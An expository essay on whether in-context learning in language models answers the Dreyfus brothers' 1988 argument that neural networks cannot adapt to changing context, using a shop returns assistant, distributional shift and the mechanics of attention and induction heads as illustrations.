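# Does in-context learning answer the objection that neural networks cannot read context?

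## Trained networks and the meanings of context

In-context learning occurs when material in a large language model's input changes how the model handles a task without changing the numerical weights set during training. For example, a model given two English phrases with their French translations, then a third English phrase alone, will usually continue with the French for the third. The ability attracted wide interest after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

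In-context learning seems to bear on a much older argument about neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made a version of it in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They argued that a network generalises in the way its designer built into it, carries that way into every situation, and so lacks the common sense to adapt when the situation changes. A model that picks up a new task from its input seems to be a counterexample, but whether it is one depends on what stays fixed in a trained network and on what "context" means, since people use the word for at least three different things.

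### What stays fixed after training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Together, the weights and connections determine the network's output for any input. Training is the search for good weights. An algorithm runs the network on an example, measures the error with a loss function, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this on further examples, millions or billions of times.

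For a language model, the examples are text, and the task is to predict the next token. A token is a whole word or a piece of one. IBM's *What is a context window?* gives a rough estimate of 1.5 tokens per word, though the rate varies between models and languages. The model learns a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be". To produce a longer answer, the software adds the new token to the end of the sequence and runs the network again.

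Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses an enormous body of text and code and produces a model that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Engineers call any such further training of an existing model fine-tuning, and a business can sometimes fine-tune a model on its own records.

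After training, a model's weights normally do not change. A customer may spend an afternoon correcting a chatbot, and its weights will be the same that evening as they were in the morning. What the model learned about the world in training therefore ends at a certain date, which developers publish. The date is 30 April 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and June 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specifications of two large commercial models. If a shop changed its rules in September 2026, neither model could have learned the new rules in training. OpenAI also lets customers lock in one version of a model, a "snapshot", so that its behaviour stays consistent. Fixed weights suit a business that has tested a system and wants it to keep working as tested.

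A trained network is a function f(x; W), where x is the input and W is the weights. During use, W stays constant but x varies, so the output varies too, as do the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. The rule that leads from input to output stays constant, and the objection concerns this rule. The small networks of the 1980s worked the same way, and the big difference since then is how much x can contain.

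In a language model, x is the content of the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can draw on when it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to a working memory, as distinct from the training data. The windows of Anthropic's larger models hold up to a million tokens, or roughly 670,000 words at IBM's rate, and images also use tokens. The user types only a little of this content. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the window also includes text that the product inserts before the user's first message, notes from earlier conversations, search results, and the whole conversation so far. The software resends the conversation at every turn because the weights have kept none of it. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise the conversation and replaces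 the conversation with the summary, which can lose details.

### Three things called context

One meaning of "context" is the text around a piece of text. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, follows a usage in linguistics and calls this the "co-text", keeping "context" for something wider that includes it. He quotes the linguist John Lyons, for whom the context of an utterance includes the relevant surrounding text and the relevant features of the situation. Durt's example is "This is a very insightful paper", which can be sincere praise or a cutting remark. The surrounding words may not show which is meant, and it helps to know who said it, to whom, and after what sort of talk.

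Durt uses "co-text" for both the text a model is trained on and the prompt it receives in use. In-context learning concerns only the prompt and anything else in the context window.

Context can also mean the situation of use, which covers who is using a system, where, when and for what purpose, whether or not any of that appears in the input. For an assistant on a shop's website, the situation includes the date, the country the shop trades in, the shop's current rules, and the fact that a refund costs real money.

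People also use "context" for something harder to define, the background of practices, habits and purposes that they share but rarely write down. A customer who says a jacket "doesn't work" on her means that it doesn't look good, while a customer who says a kettle doesn't work means that it is faulty, and no returns policy explains the difference. Durt's examples of this background include culture, personal experience and what Wittgenstein called forms of life, and he groups them with the situation.

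Shared background and particular situations are best treated separately because they reach a language model, if at all, in different ways. Nobody could type out the whole background, but people who share it wrote the training text, and their habits of speech left patterns in the weights. Durt gives roughly this explanation for why language models do as well as they do with only text. He argues that the patterns in the text are so intertwined with the practices behind them that processing the text makes up for much of what is missing. One shop's situation on a particular Tuesday arose after training, so it left no pattern in the weights, but somebody can type the relevant part in a line. Durt warns that any attempt to describe all context in words would fall short, and he is surely right, but a returns assistant doesn't need all of it.

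Durt also draws a harsher conclusion, that language models do not understand language and that sensors would supply them only with more co-text. Christopher Manning, a computer scientist whom Durt criticises at length, holds that models do learn meanings from the connections between words. The question of adaptation can be answered without settling this disagreement. If a camera over a shop's till photographs a new notice and the image goes into the context window, the notice can affect the model's next answer.

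The objection is mainly about the situation in which a network is used. Dreyfus and Dreyfus granted that a network could give the responses its designer had in mind, in the context the designer had in mind, but they thought it lacked the capacity to adapt to other contexts. They held that people get this capacity from a shared background that includes needs, bodies and culture. In-context learning uses the surrounding text and, by definition, nothing else that is new to the model. It can therefore answer the objection only to the extent that the text conveys the situation and the model uses that information properly.

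### In-context learning and its neighbours

Researchers use "in-context learning" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, the context window holds several inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input. For example, it might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then give "goodbye" without a translation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, regard this as a small part of a much broader range. Models also adapt to plain instructions, to a role such as expert translator, to explanations attached to examples, and even to a list of problems without solutions.

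Their criterion compares two ideal predictors. One sees every observation in a sequence so far, o₁ to oₜ; the other sees only the current observation oₜ and its position t. Earlier material is worth something if

E[L(π\*(o₁, …, oₜ))] < E[L(π\*(oₜ, t))],

where L is the loss, E the average over many sequences, and π\* the best possible rule for choosing an output from what the predictor sees. Lampinen and colleagues propose that training on any such sequences gives rise to some kind of in-context learning, though not necessarily a kind that extends to anything very new.

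In the broad sense of "in-context learning", a model that makes a verb agree with a subject several words back already qualifies, and Lampinen and colleagues admit that the term may start to look vacuous. They defend it with the example of a model that uses a truly new definition in its input to answer later questions correctly, which most readers would be willing to call learning. The broad sense is more useful for assessing the objection, since a shop is at least as likely to announce a new rule as to demonstrate it. But because the term covers so much, applying it to a model gives very little information about how much the model has learned.

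Three other techniques are easy to confuse with in-context learning. Retrieval searches an outside store, such as a folder of policies or the web, and places what it finds in the context window. Stored notes carry information between conversations. In Anthropic's example, the user states a preference on Tuesday, the model writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note before the user's first message. Both retrieval and stored notes put text in the window, and if that text changes how the model handles a task, the change is in-context learning. Test-time training instead updates some of the model's weights during use, training on the current input or on data derived from it. Lampinen and colleagues think this technique has begun to obscure the distinction between learning in context and learning in the weights.

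### The returns desk

Suppose a clothes shop uses a language model to handle returns on its website. It fine-tuned the model on two years of its own decisions, all made under a 30-day limit, so the limit is in the weights. On 1 September, the shop cuts the return period to 14 days without retraining the model. On 30 September, a customer asks to return a jacket bought on the 10th, 20 days earlier. The customer could return it under the old rule but not under the new one. The model's answer depends on how much information about the change is in its context window.

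| Case | What the window contains about the change |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Stated | A line in the shop's instructions: from 1 September, returns within 14 days of purchase only |
| (b) Shown by examples | Six recent decisions by staff: yes after 6, 9 and 13 days, no after 16, 22 and 27 |
| (c) Inferable from feedback | Refunds that the assistant tried to issue, some of which came back from the payment system with the bare word "rejected" |
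| (d) Absent | Nothing |

If the instructions state the change, the assistant should refuse the return and give the 14-day limit as the reason, however the customer words the request. But the instructions may still not settle which limit applies, as when a customer writes on 5 September about a jacket bought on 16 August, under the old promise. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling in routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. That is a fair standard for a returns desk, so the assistant should check with the shop's staff before it replies to this customer.

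If the network has only the decided cases, it should still refuse the 20-day return, because 20 days is well inside the range of refusals. It should also give six recent decisions more weight than two years of older ones. But the examples fix the limit less exactly than a statement would, because 13, 14 and 15 days all fit. A good response to a 15-day-old purchase is therefore to ask about the limit, or at least to treat 14 days as a guess. People would also guess 14, because shops tend to count in weeks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests also have more than one possible answer, and that most people choose the same one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.

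Rejected actions provide even less information, and it comes late. A single rejection may be due to an expired card. But suppose refunds have failed on purchases 18, 21 and 26 days old, and one has gone through on a purchase 8 days old. The most likely explanation is then the age of the purchase. A good assistant stops issuing refunds on older purchases, reports the pattern to staff, and makes no promises to the customer with the jacket until staff reply. It cannot tell what the new limit is, since anything from 8 to 17 days fits. The assistant can see this pattern only if the rejections are in the same context window. If every customer gets a fresh conversation, each window may contain only one rejection, unless the software carries notes from one conversation to the next.

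When the change is absent from the input, the assistant can get the number 14 from it only by luck. If the assistant can look up the current policy, it should do so before it pays out, and retrieval then turns the absent change into a stated one. Otherwise, it should offer 30 days as the rule it has, make clear that the rule may be out of date, and leave the refund to staff. It would be unfair to ask for much more, since a clerk just back from a month's holiday would also say 30 days. But the clerk would probably see the new notice by the till within the hour, or overhear a colleague turning somebody away, without looking for either.

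## The objection and its premises

Neural networks had just come back into fashion when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote about them. A new book on the subject had sold six thousand copies on its first day. The brothers' article appeared in a 1988 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In that issue, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, founders and critics of the field argued over its prospects.

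Most of the article is about the rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote down facts as symbols and gave the computer explicit rules for manipulating them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that this approach was failing because it assumed that every domain has a theory, a set of basic elements and principles that explains how people act in it. Everyday life may have no such theory. Marvin Minsky, a leader of the field, had hoped to supply common sense by cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts, but the job turned out to be far harder. The objection to neural networks comes at the end, on pages 37 to 39.

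### The argument

Everyone who builds neural networks agrees that a network must generalise. After training on enough inputs paired with a certain output, it should give that output for new inputs of the same type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked what counts as the same type. The designer has a definition in mind and says the network has failed to generalise when it gives an unexpected answer. But one could equally say that the network had been following a different definition all along.

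Designers dealt with this by limiting the network in advance to a set of possible generalisations, called the hypothesis space. After enough examples, only one generalisation in the set fits, and the network then gives the output its designer regards as right. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought this was fine for toy problems. Outside such problems, they thought, much of what makes people intelligent is "generalizing in ways that are appropriate to a context", and the designer has chosen the hypothesis space with one context in mind.

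If the hypothesis space is wide, therefore, nobody can be sure which generalisation the network will learn. The designer can narrow the space, but any sensible generalisations then come from the designer's judgement and extend only to what the designer foresaw.

The brothers did not number their steps, but the argument comes to five premises:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many generalisations.
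2. Which of these is reasonable depends on the context.
3. A network's design and training settle which one it applies.
4. So in a changed context the network applies the old generalisation, and it cannot tell that this is now wrong.
5. Only shared needs, a body and a culture could supply the missing sense of what is appropriate.

### Many rules for the same examples

Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4. The next number could be 8, if each number is double the one before, or 7, if the numbers increase by 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The formulas for the nth number are 2ⁿ⁻¹ and 1 + n(n − 1)/2, and both give 1, 2 and 4 for the first three.

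Infinitely many other formulas fit the first three terms. Adding k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to either formula, where k is any number, leaves those terms unchanged but changes the fourth by 6k, so the fourth term can be anything. Seeing a fourth term would rule out most of these formulas, but including the extra factor (n − 4) in the added expression would again give infinitely many that fit.

Premise 1 is therefore mathematical, and no observation could refute it. Observation could only show that it causes few problems in practice. If networks with different starting weights learned from the same examples and then agreed with one another, and with people, about new inputs, the other rules that fit the examples would not be a concern. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, expected the opposite. They held that networks could agree on tens of thousands of training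 cases and still differ completely on new ones, because of details such as their starting weights. They also complained that the success stories of the time came from trying many networks and publicising the best.

Their best-known illustration is a story about the US army, which supposedly trained a network to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden among the trees. The network did well, even on photographs it had not seen in training, but failed when the researchers took a new batch. They had photographed the original tanks on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus (1992) tells this story as fact in the introduction to his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The brothers call it a legend, though, so it illustrates the objection well but is poor evidence for it.

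The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes a real experiment of the same kind. In 1997, he trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks then handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for instance, a network answered 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, and make that one 0" fit the training examples equally well. The networks had learned the second rule, and Marcus found that adding units or layers did not help.

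People would choose plain copying at once, but the examples alone do not make it right, which is premise 2. If the numbers were prices rounded down to the nearest twopence because a till had run out of pennies, the correct answer for 15 would be 14. The premise also applies to the number sequence. A biologist who counts dividing cells and finds 1, 2 and 4 should expect 8 next. A cook who uses straight cuts to divide a pancake into as many pieces as possible gets 1 piece with no cuts, 2 with one cut and 4 with two, but at most 7 with three.

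Dreyfus gives a more lifelike example in the 1992 introduction. A baseball manager replaces one batter with another who has a lower batting average, and the team's owner complains. The manager answers that the new batter does better in day games, and this was a day game. The owner replies that he does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. All these statistics are correct, and adding more would not show which ones should count in this game. Dreyfus thought that only experience lets a manager see that. Knowing which facts are relevant requires knowing what sort of situation it is, which in turn requires recalling the relevant past situations. He called this the circularity of relevance, and it is close to what philosophers call the frame problem.

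A single built-in preference, such as a preference for the simplest rule, would count against premise 2 if it gave reasonable answers in every setting. This may be roughly true in some fields. The brothers saw no obvious theoretical reason why networks should fail at chess, where human needs and social habits matter little. But the premise is plainly true of the clothes shop's returns assistant, since a 30-day limit was right in August and wrong in September.

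### From a fixed network to a fixed rule

Premise 3 can mean two things. The weaker claim is that a network's weights and connections determine its output for any given input. This is true of every network whose weights stay fixed during use, including the largest language models. The stronger claim is that design and training determine one generalisation for a task, which the network then applies in all circumstances.

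The argument needs the stronger claim, which does not follow from the weaker one. If the input contains the word "cells" or "pancake" as well as the numbers 1, 2, 4, a single fixed function can give 8 for "cells" and 7 for "pancake". It would therefore count against premise 3 if one network, with the same weights, got the same question in two settings and gave the answer that suits each. A sceptic could reply that the designer had built in two rules and a switch, so the result would count for much more if nobody had prepared the network for those settings.

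Dreyfus saw at least part of this gap. In the 1992 introduction, he used "neural net" to mean a multilayer perceptron, the most common type at the time, in which signals pass through layers of units from input to output. He pointed out that the brain is different because recent events leave it in an internal state that helps determine how it responds to the next input. He thought researchers could in principle give an artificial network such a state, which would act as its perspective on a problem. But nobody knew how to do this properly, and he expected it to take a breakthrough.

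Ten years later, Dreyfus returned to the idea with more enthusiasm in *Intelligence without representation* (2002). He wrote that if earlier inputs have already activated a network's inner units when a new input arrives, this activity might correspond to the expectations an expert brings to a situation. This is a large concession, because it accepts that the same network can treat the same input differently depending on what has just happened, with no change to its weights. The remaining dispute was whether anyone could build a network that did this well.

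### Failing to adapt and failing to notice

Premise 4 combines two claims. One is that a network will keep applying its old generalisation, which follows from premise 2 and the strong form of premise 3. On this claim, a returns assistant that has learned to accept jackets for 30 days will keep doing so when the setting changes. A network that changed its answers correctly when the setting changed would be evidence against this claim.

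It does not follow that the network cannot detect that anything is wrong. A network with only an out-of-date rule to apply might still give a reliable sign that the rule has stopped working, just as a driver who doesn't know the way can still know that she is lost. The 1988 article does not explicitly say that networks cannot detect such failures, but Dreyfus did in 1992, when he wrote that they "lack the ability to recognize situations in which what they have learned is inappropriate". On this view, people have to notice the failures and supply new training examples.

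He thought the worst case was a structural change, such as the energy crisis that the oil exporters' organisation OPEC set off in 1973. After such a change, even the human trainer may not know the right answers. The example also shows why it helps to keep the two claims apart, since an economist in 1973 would have known that the old forecasting rule was suspect without having a better one to offer.

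A network could provide evidence against this second claim by becoming less confident, asking a question or declining to act more often when its rule is out of date than when the rule still holds. The comparison matters because an assistant that doubted every answer would catch every change in the shop's policy but would be useless.

Dreyfus did not think machines were bound to fail here. He wanted a system that would learn on its own and adapt its responses as its environment changed, and he saw a small step towards this in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of correct answers. If conditions change, the rewards change too, and the program adapts. A backgammon program had already reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But such a program still had to generalise to situations it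 had never met, which brought back the original problem. Somebody also had to define what counted as a reward, which is easy in backgammon but much harder in ordinary life.

### The body and the culture

Premise 5 goes beyond the others by specifying where the missing sense of context must come from. In the 1988 article, it applies to a network that learns from its own experience instead of from examples a trainer has chosen. The brothers argued that such a network must share the human sense of which outputs are appropriate, and that this requires human needs, desires and emotions, goals picked up from a culture, and a body like ours that can move and be injured.

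Dreyfus later explained how a body might help people to generalise alike. The structure of the brain limits which responses are possible. The body affects what a person comes across, how often and in what order, so that things within easy reach make an impression early. People also learn to treat situations as similar when similar responses bring satisfaction, and what satisfies them depends on their needs. A network with no front or back and no feelings about failure would have none of this. Dreyfus thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that such a network would respond to the similarities that people see.

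The philosopher Brey (2001) points out in *Hubert Dreyfus* that this position is ambiguous. Dreyfus may mean that intelligence is spread through the whole body, or only that it needs a body to develop. On the second reading, a network without a body might still acquire some of the results of that development from people who have bodies.

Because premise 5 contains the word "only", one clear exception would refute it. The exception would have to be a system with no body, needs or upbringing that generalised as people do across many unrelated settings, including new ones. Success in one narrow field would not be enough, since the brothers had already allowed for chess. Even if premise 5 were refuted, premises 1 to 4 could still count against a particular network, because it might lack some other source of common sense.

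### What the brothers did not claim

In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus were much less sure of their case against neural networks than of their case against symbolic AI. They thought symbolic AI rested on the false assumption that there must be a theory of every domain. Neural networks, they wrote, were not committed to this or any other philosophical assumption. They said only that the common-sense problem, which had held up symbolic AI for fifteen years, "may be looming" for networks, and that building a network sufficiently like the brain "may be just too hard". Brey reports that the basic ideas behind networks fit Dreyfus's own view of intelligence as know-how that people acquire through experience. The obstacle was the complexity of what a network would have to learn.

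By 1992, Dreyfus was more definite, saying that the common-sense problem "resurfaces" in work on networks and threatens its progress. He never assessed today's systems. Martin and Williams observe in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* that he died in 2017, before large language models were widely available. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger argue from case studies that contemporary networks have taken up his challenge.

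In the 1988 article, the brothers concluded that if a designer restricts a network to the responses that suit one context, the network will lack the common sense to adapt to others. They did not discuss a network whose input includes a description of its context, so they did not deny that a network could use such a description. People sometimes reduce the objection to the slogan "neural networks cannot read context", which is stronger than anything in the article.

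The slogan is also much easier to refute than the 1988 argument. If a returns assistant reads that the limit is now 14 days and refuses a 20-day-old jacket, the slogan is false. The 1988 argument is about cases the instruction doesn't settle, such as the jacket bought in August under the old promise. For Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the important question would be whether the network detected that the new limit might not apply to that jacket.

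### A changing world and a shifted distribution

Later critics made similar complaints without the philosophy. Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens his list to the survey that Dreyfus made decades earlier. One concern is that deep learning presumes a largely stable world, so it should work best on problems like the board game Go, whose rules never vary, and less well in politics or economics. Marcus thought that systems for predicting stock prices would probably fail as Google Flu Trends had. That system used people's searches to track influenza, and it did very well at first but then missed the peak of the 2013 season.

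This complaint is about drift, a change over time in the facts or rules of a task. The brothers' argument is wider, since contexts can also differ at the same moment. An assistant that serves two shops with different return periods can make mistakes even when nothing has changed at either shop. Marcus's complaint is also less specific to neural networks. *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018), a reply to him, points out that much the same is true of any system that models the world through its statistics, which covers most of AI. That seems right, but showing that the problem is more general does not reduce it.

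Marcus also disagreed with the Dreyfus brothers about the solution. He wanted to supplement deep learning with other techniques, and he believed that people learn abstract rules using something like algebraic variables. The brothers had thought it premature even to consider combining networks with symbolic methods.

Marcus's complaint that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition also looks weak now. People who are told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether they have one. Language models now handle such definitions easily, with no change to their weights. However, a definition in the input is a stated change, and a model that uses stated changes well can still make mistakes when a change isn't mentioned.

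*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats unmentioned changes as an engineering problem it calls distributional change, often known as distributional shift. Developers train a system on data from one distribution, p₀, and people then use it on data from another, p\*. A cleaning robot trained in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its mistakes.

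According to the paper, a system under such a shift should often perform well on p\*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. These two goals match the two halves of premise 4. But the paper treats the failures as faults to reduce with better methods, and does not suggest that fixing them requires a human body.

One method assumes that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and write it as

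p₀(y | x) = p\*(y | x),

where x is the input and y the correct output. Developers can then give each training example a weight of p\*(x)/p₀(x), a multiplier unrelated to the weights inside the network. If a certain kind of request made up 1% of the training data but makes up 20% in use, each example of it counts 20 times. The method becomes unreliable when p₀ and p\* are far apart, because a few examples get enormous weights. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also warns that the assumption itself is untestable, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

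Another method tries to estimate a system's error rate from new inputs alone, without the correct answers. It too needs assumptions, for instance about how the system's errors relate to one another. But it might work even where accurate predictions are hopeless, since the system would only have to report that its error rate is high. If so, a network could detect that its rule was failing before anyone had found a better one.

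If x is only the customer's request, the clothes shop's new policy changes p(y | x), so it is not a covariate shift. The right answer to "May I return a jacket I bought 20 days ago?" was yes in August and is no in September. If the shop adds a line about the 14-day limit, x becomes the request together with that line, and the right answer to this longer input would have been no in August too. The change of rule is then a change of input, and a network with fixed weights can respond to it correctly if its training has taught it to use such lines. Without the line, if the rest of the input is the same as in August, the network will compute the same probabilities for its answer as it did then.

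## How fixed weights can produce changing behaviour

If the strong form of premise 3 were true, a returns assistant with fixed weights could not change its answer when the shop adds a line about its 14-day limit. The flaw in the premise shows up if one splits the input in two:

answer = f(context, query; W)

Here the query is the customer's question, the context is everything else in the context window, and W is the weights.

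If we hold the context constant and vary only the query, f becomes a map from questions to answers. Fixing W fixes f but not this map, because the map can change with the context, as it does between the shop's August and September instructions. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) study trained networks this way in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, holding the examples in the input constant and treating the output as a function of only the last item.

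In 1988 it seemed safe to assume that fixed weights meant fixed generalisation, because the usual classifier received only the query. The network in the tank legend received a photograph, and Marcus's networks received a binary number. With no context to vary, fixed weights gave f only one map from query to output, so anyone who wanted a different map had to retrain the network.

A defender of the premise can reply that f is itself a generalisation, since training determines which map goes with which context. This is true, and much of the objection still stands, because a network can select the wrong map. But a defender who says this can no longer claim that a trained network answers the same way in every situation. How large a concession this is depends on how many maps there are and whether somebody had to prepare each one. Even a very simple task can have an unlimited number of maps. Lampinen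 and colleagues describe a memory task in which a network receives a list of numbers and must reproduce it after a delay. A trained network can do this with lists that never occurred in training, though few people would call it learning.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the effect widely known. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples to apply it to a task. Brown and colleagues disliked this partly because a large model trained on narrow data can learn accidental patterns, which is the danger in the tank story. They trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and a context window of 2,048 tokens, and tested it on dozens of tasks without changing any weights. In the "zero-shot" condition, the window held only an instruction. It also held one worked example in the "one-shot" condition,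 and usually between 10 and 100 in the "few-shot" condition.

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. The examples added only about seven points, which makes sense because examples of quiz questions do not contain the answers to other quiz questions. GPT-3 also unscrambled words, removed stray symbols from them, and used a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition. These results are better evidence of adaptation, since the context supplied something the model needed. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

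Few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, so larger models seemed to make better use of their context. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, not specifically to learn from examples. Brown and colleagues noted that the term "in-context learning" left open whether the model learned a new task or recognised one from training (see the next section).

### Attention

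GPT-3 is a transformer, like most large language models since. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers, 96 in GPT-3. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, which is how the context affects the answer.

Attention first multiplies each token's vector by each of three tables of weights, producing three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. ("Query" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to the customer's question.) Roughly, a token's query represents what information would be useful at that point in the text, its key represents what information it can provide, and its value is the information it passes on. The network then compares the query of the current token, j, with the key of each token i up to that point. It does this by multiplying the two vectors entry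 by entry and adding up the products, with a high total indicating a good match.

A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

where sᵢ is the score for token i. If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% and the others about 11% each. Finally, the network adds up the values in these proportions, multiplies the sum by another table of weights, P, and adds the result to the current token's vector:

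eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

One set of these tables is called an attention head. A layer has several heads that run in parallel, followed by an ordinary feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

A multilayer perceptron, the network Dreyfus had in mind, multiplies the signal from one unit to the next by a weight that doesn't change after training. A trained transformer also has fixed weights, but its attention multiplies the signal from one token to another by a share, which it computes afresh from the two tokens and their competitors. The transformer therefore has fixed rules for deciding which parts of the input should affect which others, but the resulting pattern of influence can be different every time. Because the shares have to add up to 1, a relevant line competes with everything else in the window, which can be a problem in long inputs.

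### Copying from earlier in the text

Two attention heads in different layers can form a circuit that Olsson and colleagues identified in 2022 and called an induction head. The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed. Suppose a conversation mentions a customer called Orla Venn, about whom the weights contain nothing, and the word "Orla" appears again some lines later. The head in the earlier layer has already added a record of the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Venn" includes the information "comes after Orla". The head in the later layer compares the new "Orla" with these records and finds a match at "Venn". It attends mostly to that position, and the value it passes on from there makes "Venn" the likely next word.

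The circuit needs the first step because a head cannot look up what follows "Orla" until a single vector contains information about both "Orla" and what follows it. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical result that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the same job.

Chan and colleagues also analyse a softer version, which looks for similar inputs instead of identical ones. It takes an average of the outputs in the context, giving each a share that shrinks with the distance d between its input xᵢ and the new input x:

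prediction = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−d(xᵢ, x)) / Σₖ exp(−d(xₖ, x)).

This can handle the returns desk when the new policy appears only in examples. The staff accepted returns after 6, 9 and 13 days and refused them after 16, 22 and 27. If d is the difference in days divided by 5, then for a jacket bought 20 days ago, the three refusals get 77% of the total and the answer is no. For a jacket bought 10 days ago, the three acceptances get 81% and the answer is yes. If the staff had made the opposite decision in all six cases, the same formula with the same constants would have given the opposite answers.

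But an average can't fall outside the range of the values being averaged. Suppose the context shows that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4, and the new input is 3. Most people would answer 6, but an average of 2 and 4 can't be more than 4, however the formula distributes the shares. To get 6, the network has to infer a rule and apply it.

### Fitting a line without changing a weight

The ordinary way to fit a rule to examples is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Take the rule y = wx, where w is the slope of a line, and start with w = 0. The loss for N examples is

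L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent moves w in the direction that reduces this loss fastest:

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

The learning rate η sets the step size. With η = 0.4 and two examples, η/N is 0.2. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new slope is 0.2 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 2. The prediction for 3 is then 2 × 3 = 6.

Attention can produce the same number without ever storing a slope. Leave out the softmax, so that the scores no longer have to add up to 1; researchers call this linear attention. Let each example's key be its x, let its value be its y, and let the query be the new input, 3. The scores are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6. If the table P multiplies everything by 0.2, the output is

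0.2 × (2·3 + 4·6) = 6.

The two calculations agree because they differ only in the order of operations. Gradient descent adds up the products of x and y and then multiplies the sum by 3, while attention multiplies each x by 3 first. If the context instead contains (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same fixed weights give 0.2 × (−1·3 − 2·6) = −3, which is correct for a line with slope −1. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) prove that a single layer of linear attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent for inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions.

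The step of 0.2 in the worked example happens to give exactly the right slope, because 0.2 is one fifth and the squares of 1 and 2 add up to 5. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which lie on the same line, the slope comes out as 4 and the answer for 3 is 12, twice what it should be. The step size is part of the weights, so training has to set it to suit the contexts the model is likely to be given. The premise's defender has a point here, because although the same weights can fit many different lines, how well they do so still depends on whether the new examples resemble those used in training.

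### What small transformers learn

A hand-built example shows only that fixed weights could produce changing behaviour. Three teams trained small transformers on the same kind of problem to find out whether ordinary training produces such weights.

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with about 9.5 million weights on linear functions, with no text. Each training sequence came from a new linear function of 20 numbers, with random coefficients, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it. On functions not seen in training, it did almost as well as least squares, the standard statistical method and the best possible one for this problem. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

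Garg and colleagues found that the network was not just reusing the closest function from its training. It had been trained on 32 million functions, but using the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the error they observed. They also trained a network on only 10,000 different functions, for which the best match would have left an error of about 0.5, and it did about as well as the original. So the network had not simply learned a set of rules and how to switch between them. Its training had prepared it for linear functions in general, but not for the particular function in the test. With suitable training, similar networks also learned small decision trees and simple neural networks from examples in the context.

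Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were nearly identical to those of one step of gradient descent. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were also nearly identical to the ones the researchers had constructed, and averaging the two sets left the performance unchanged. When the researchers moved the inputs outside the training range, the layer got worse in the same way that gradient descent did. Networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, but a modified form of gradient descent, which also transforms the inputs at each step, described them well. In another experiment, each input and its target value arrived as separate tokens, as they would in text. The first layer then learned to copy neighbouring tokens together, much as in an induction head,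 and the second carried out a gradient step.

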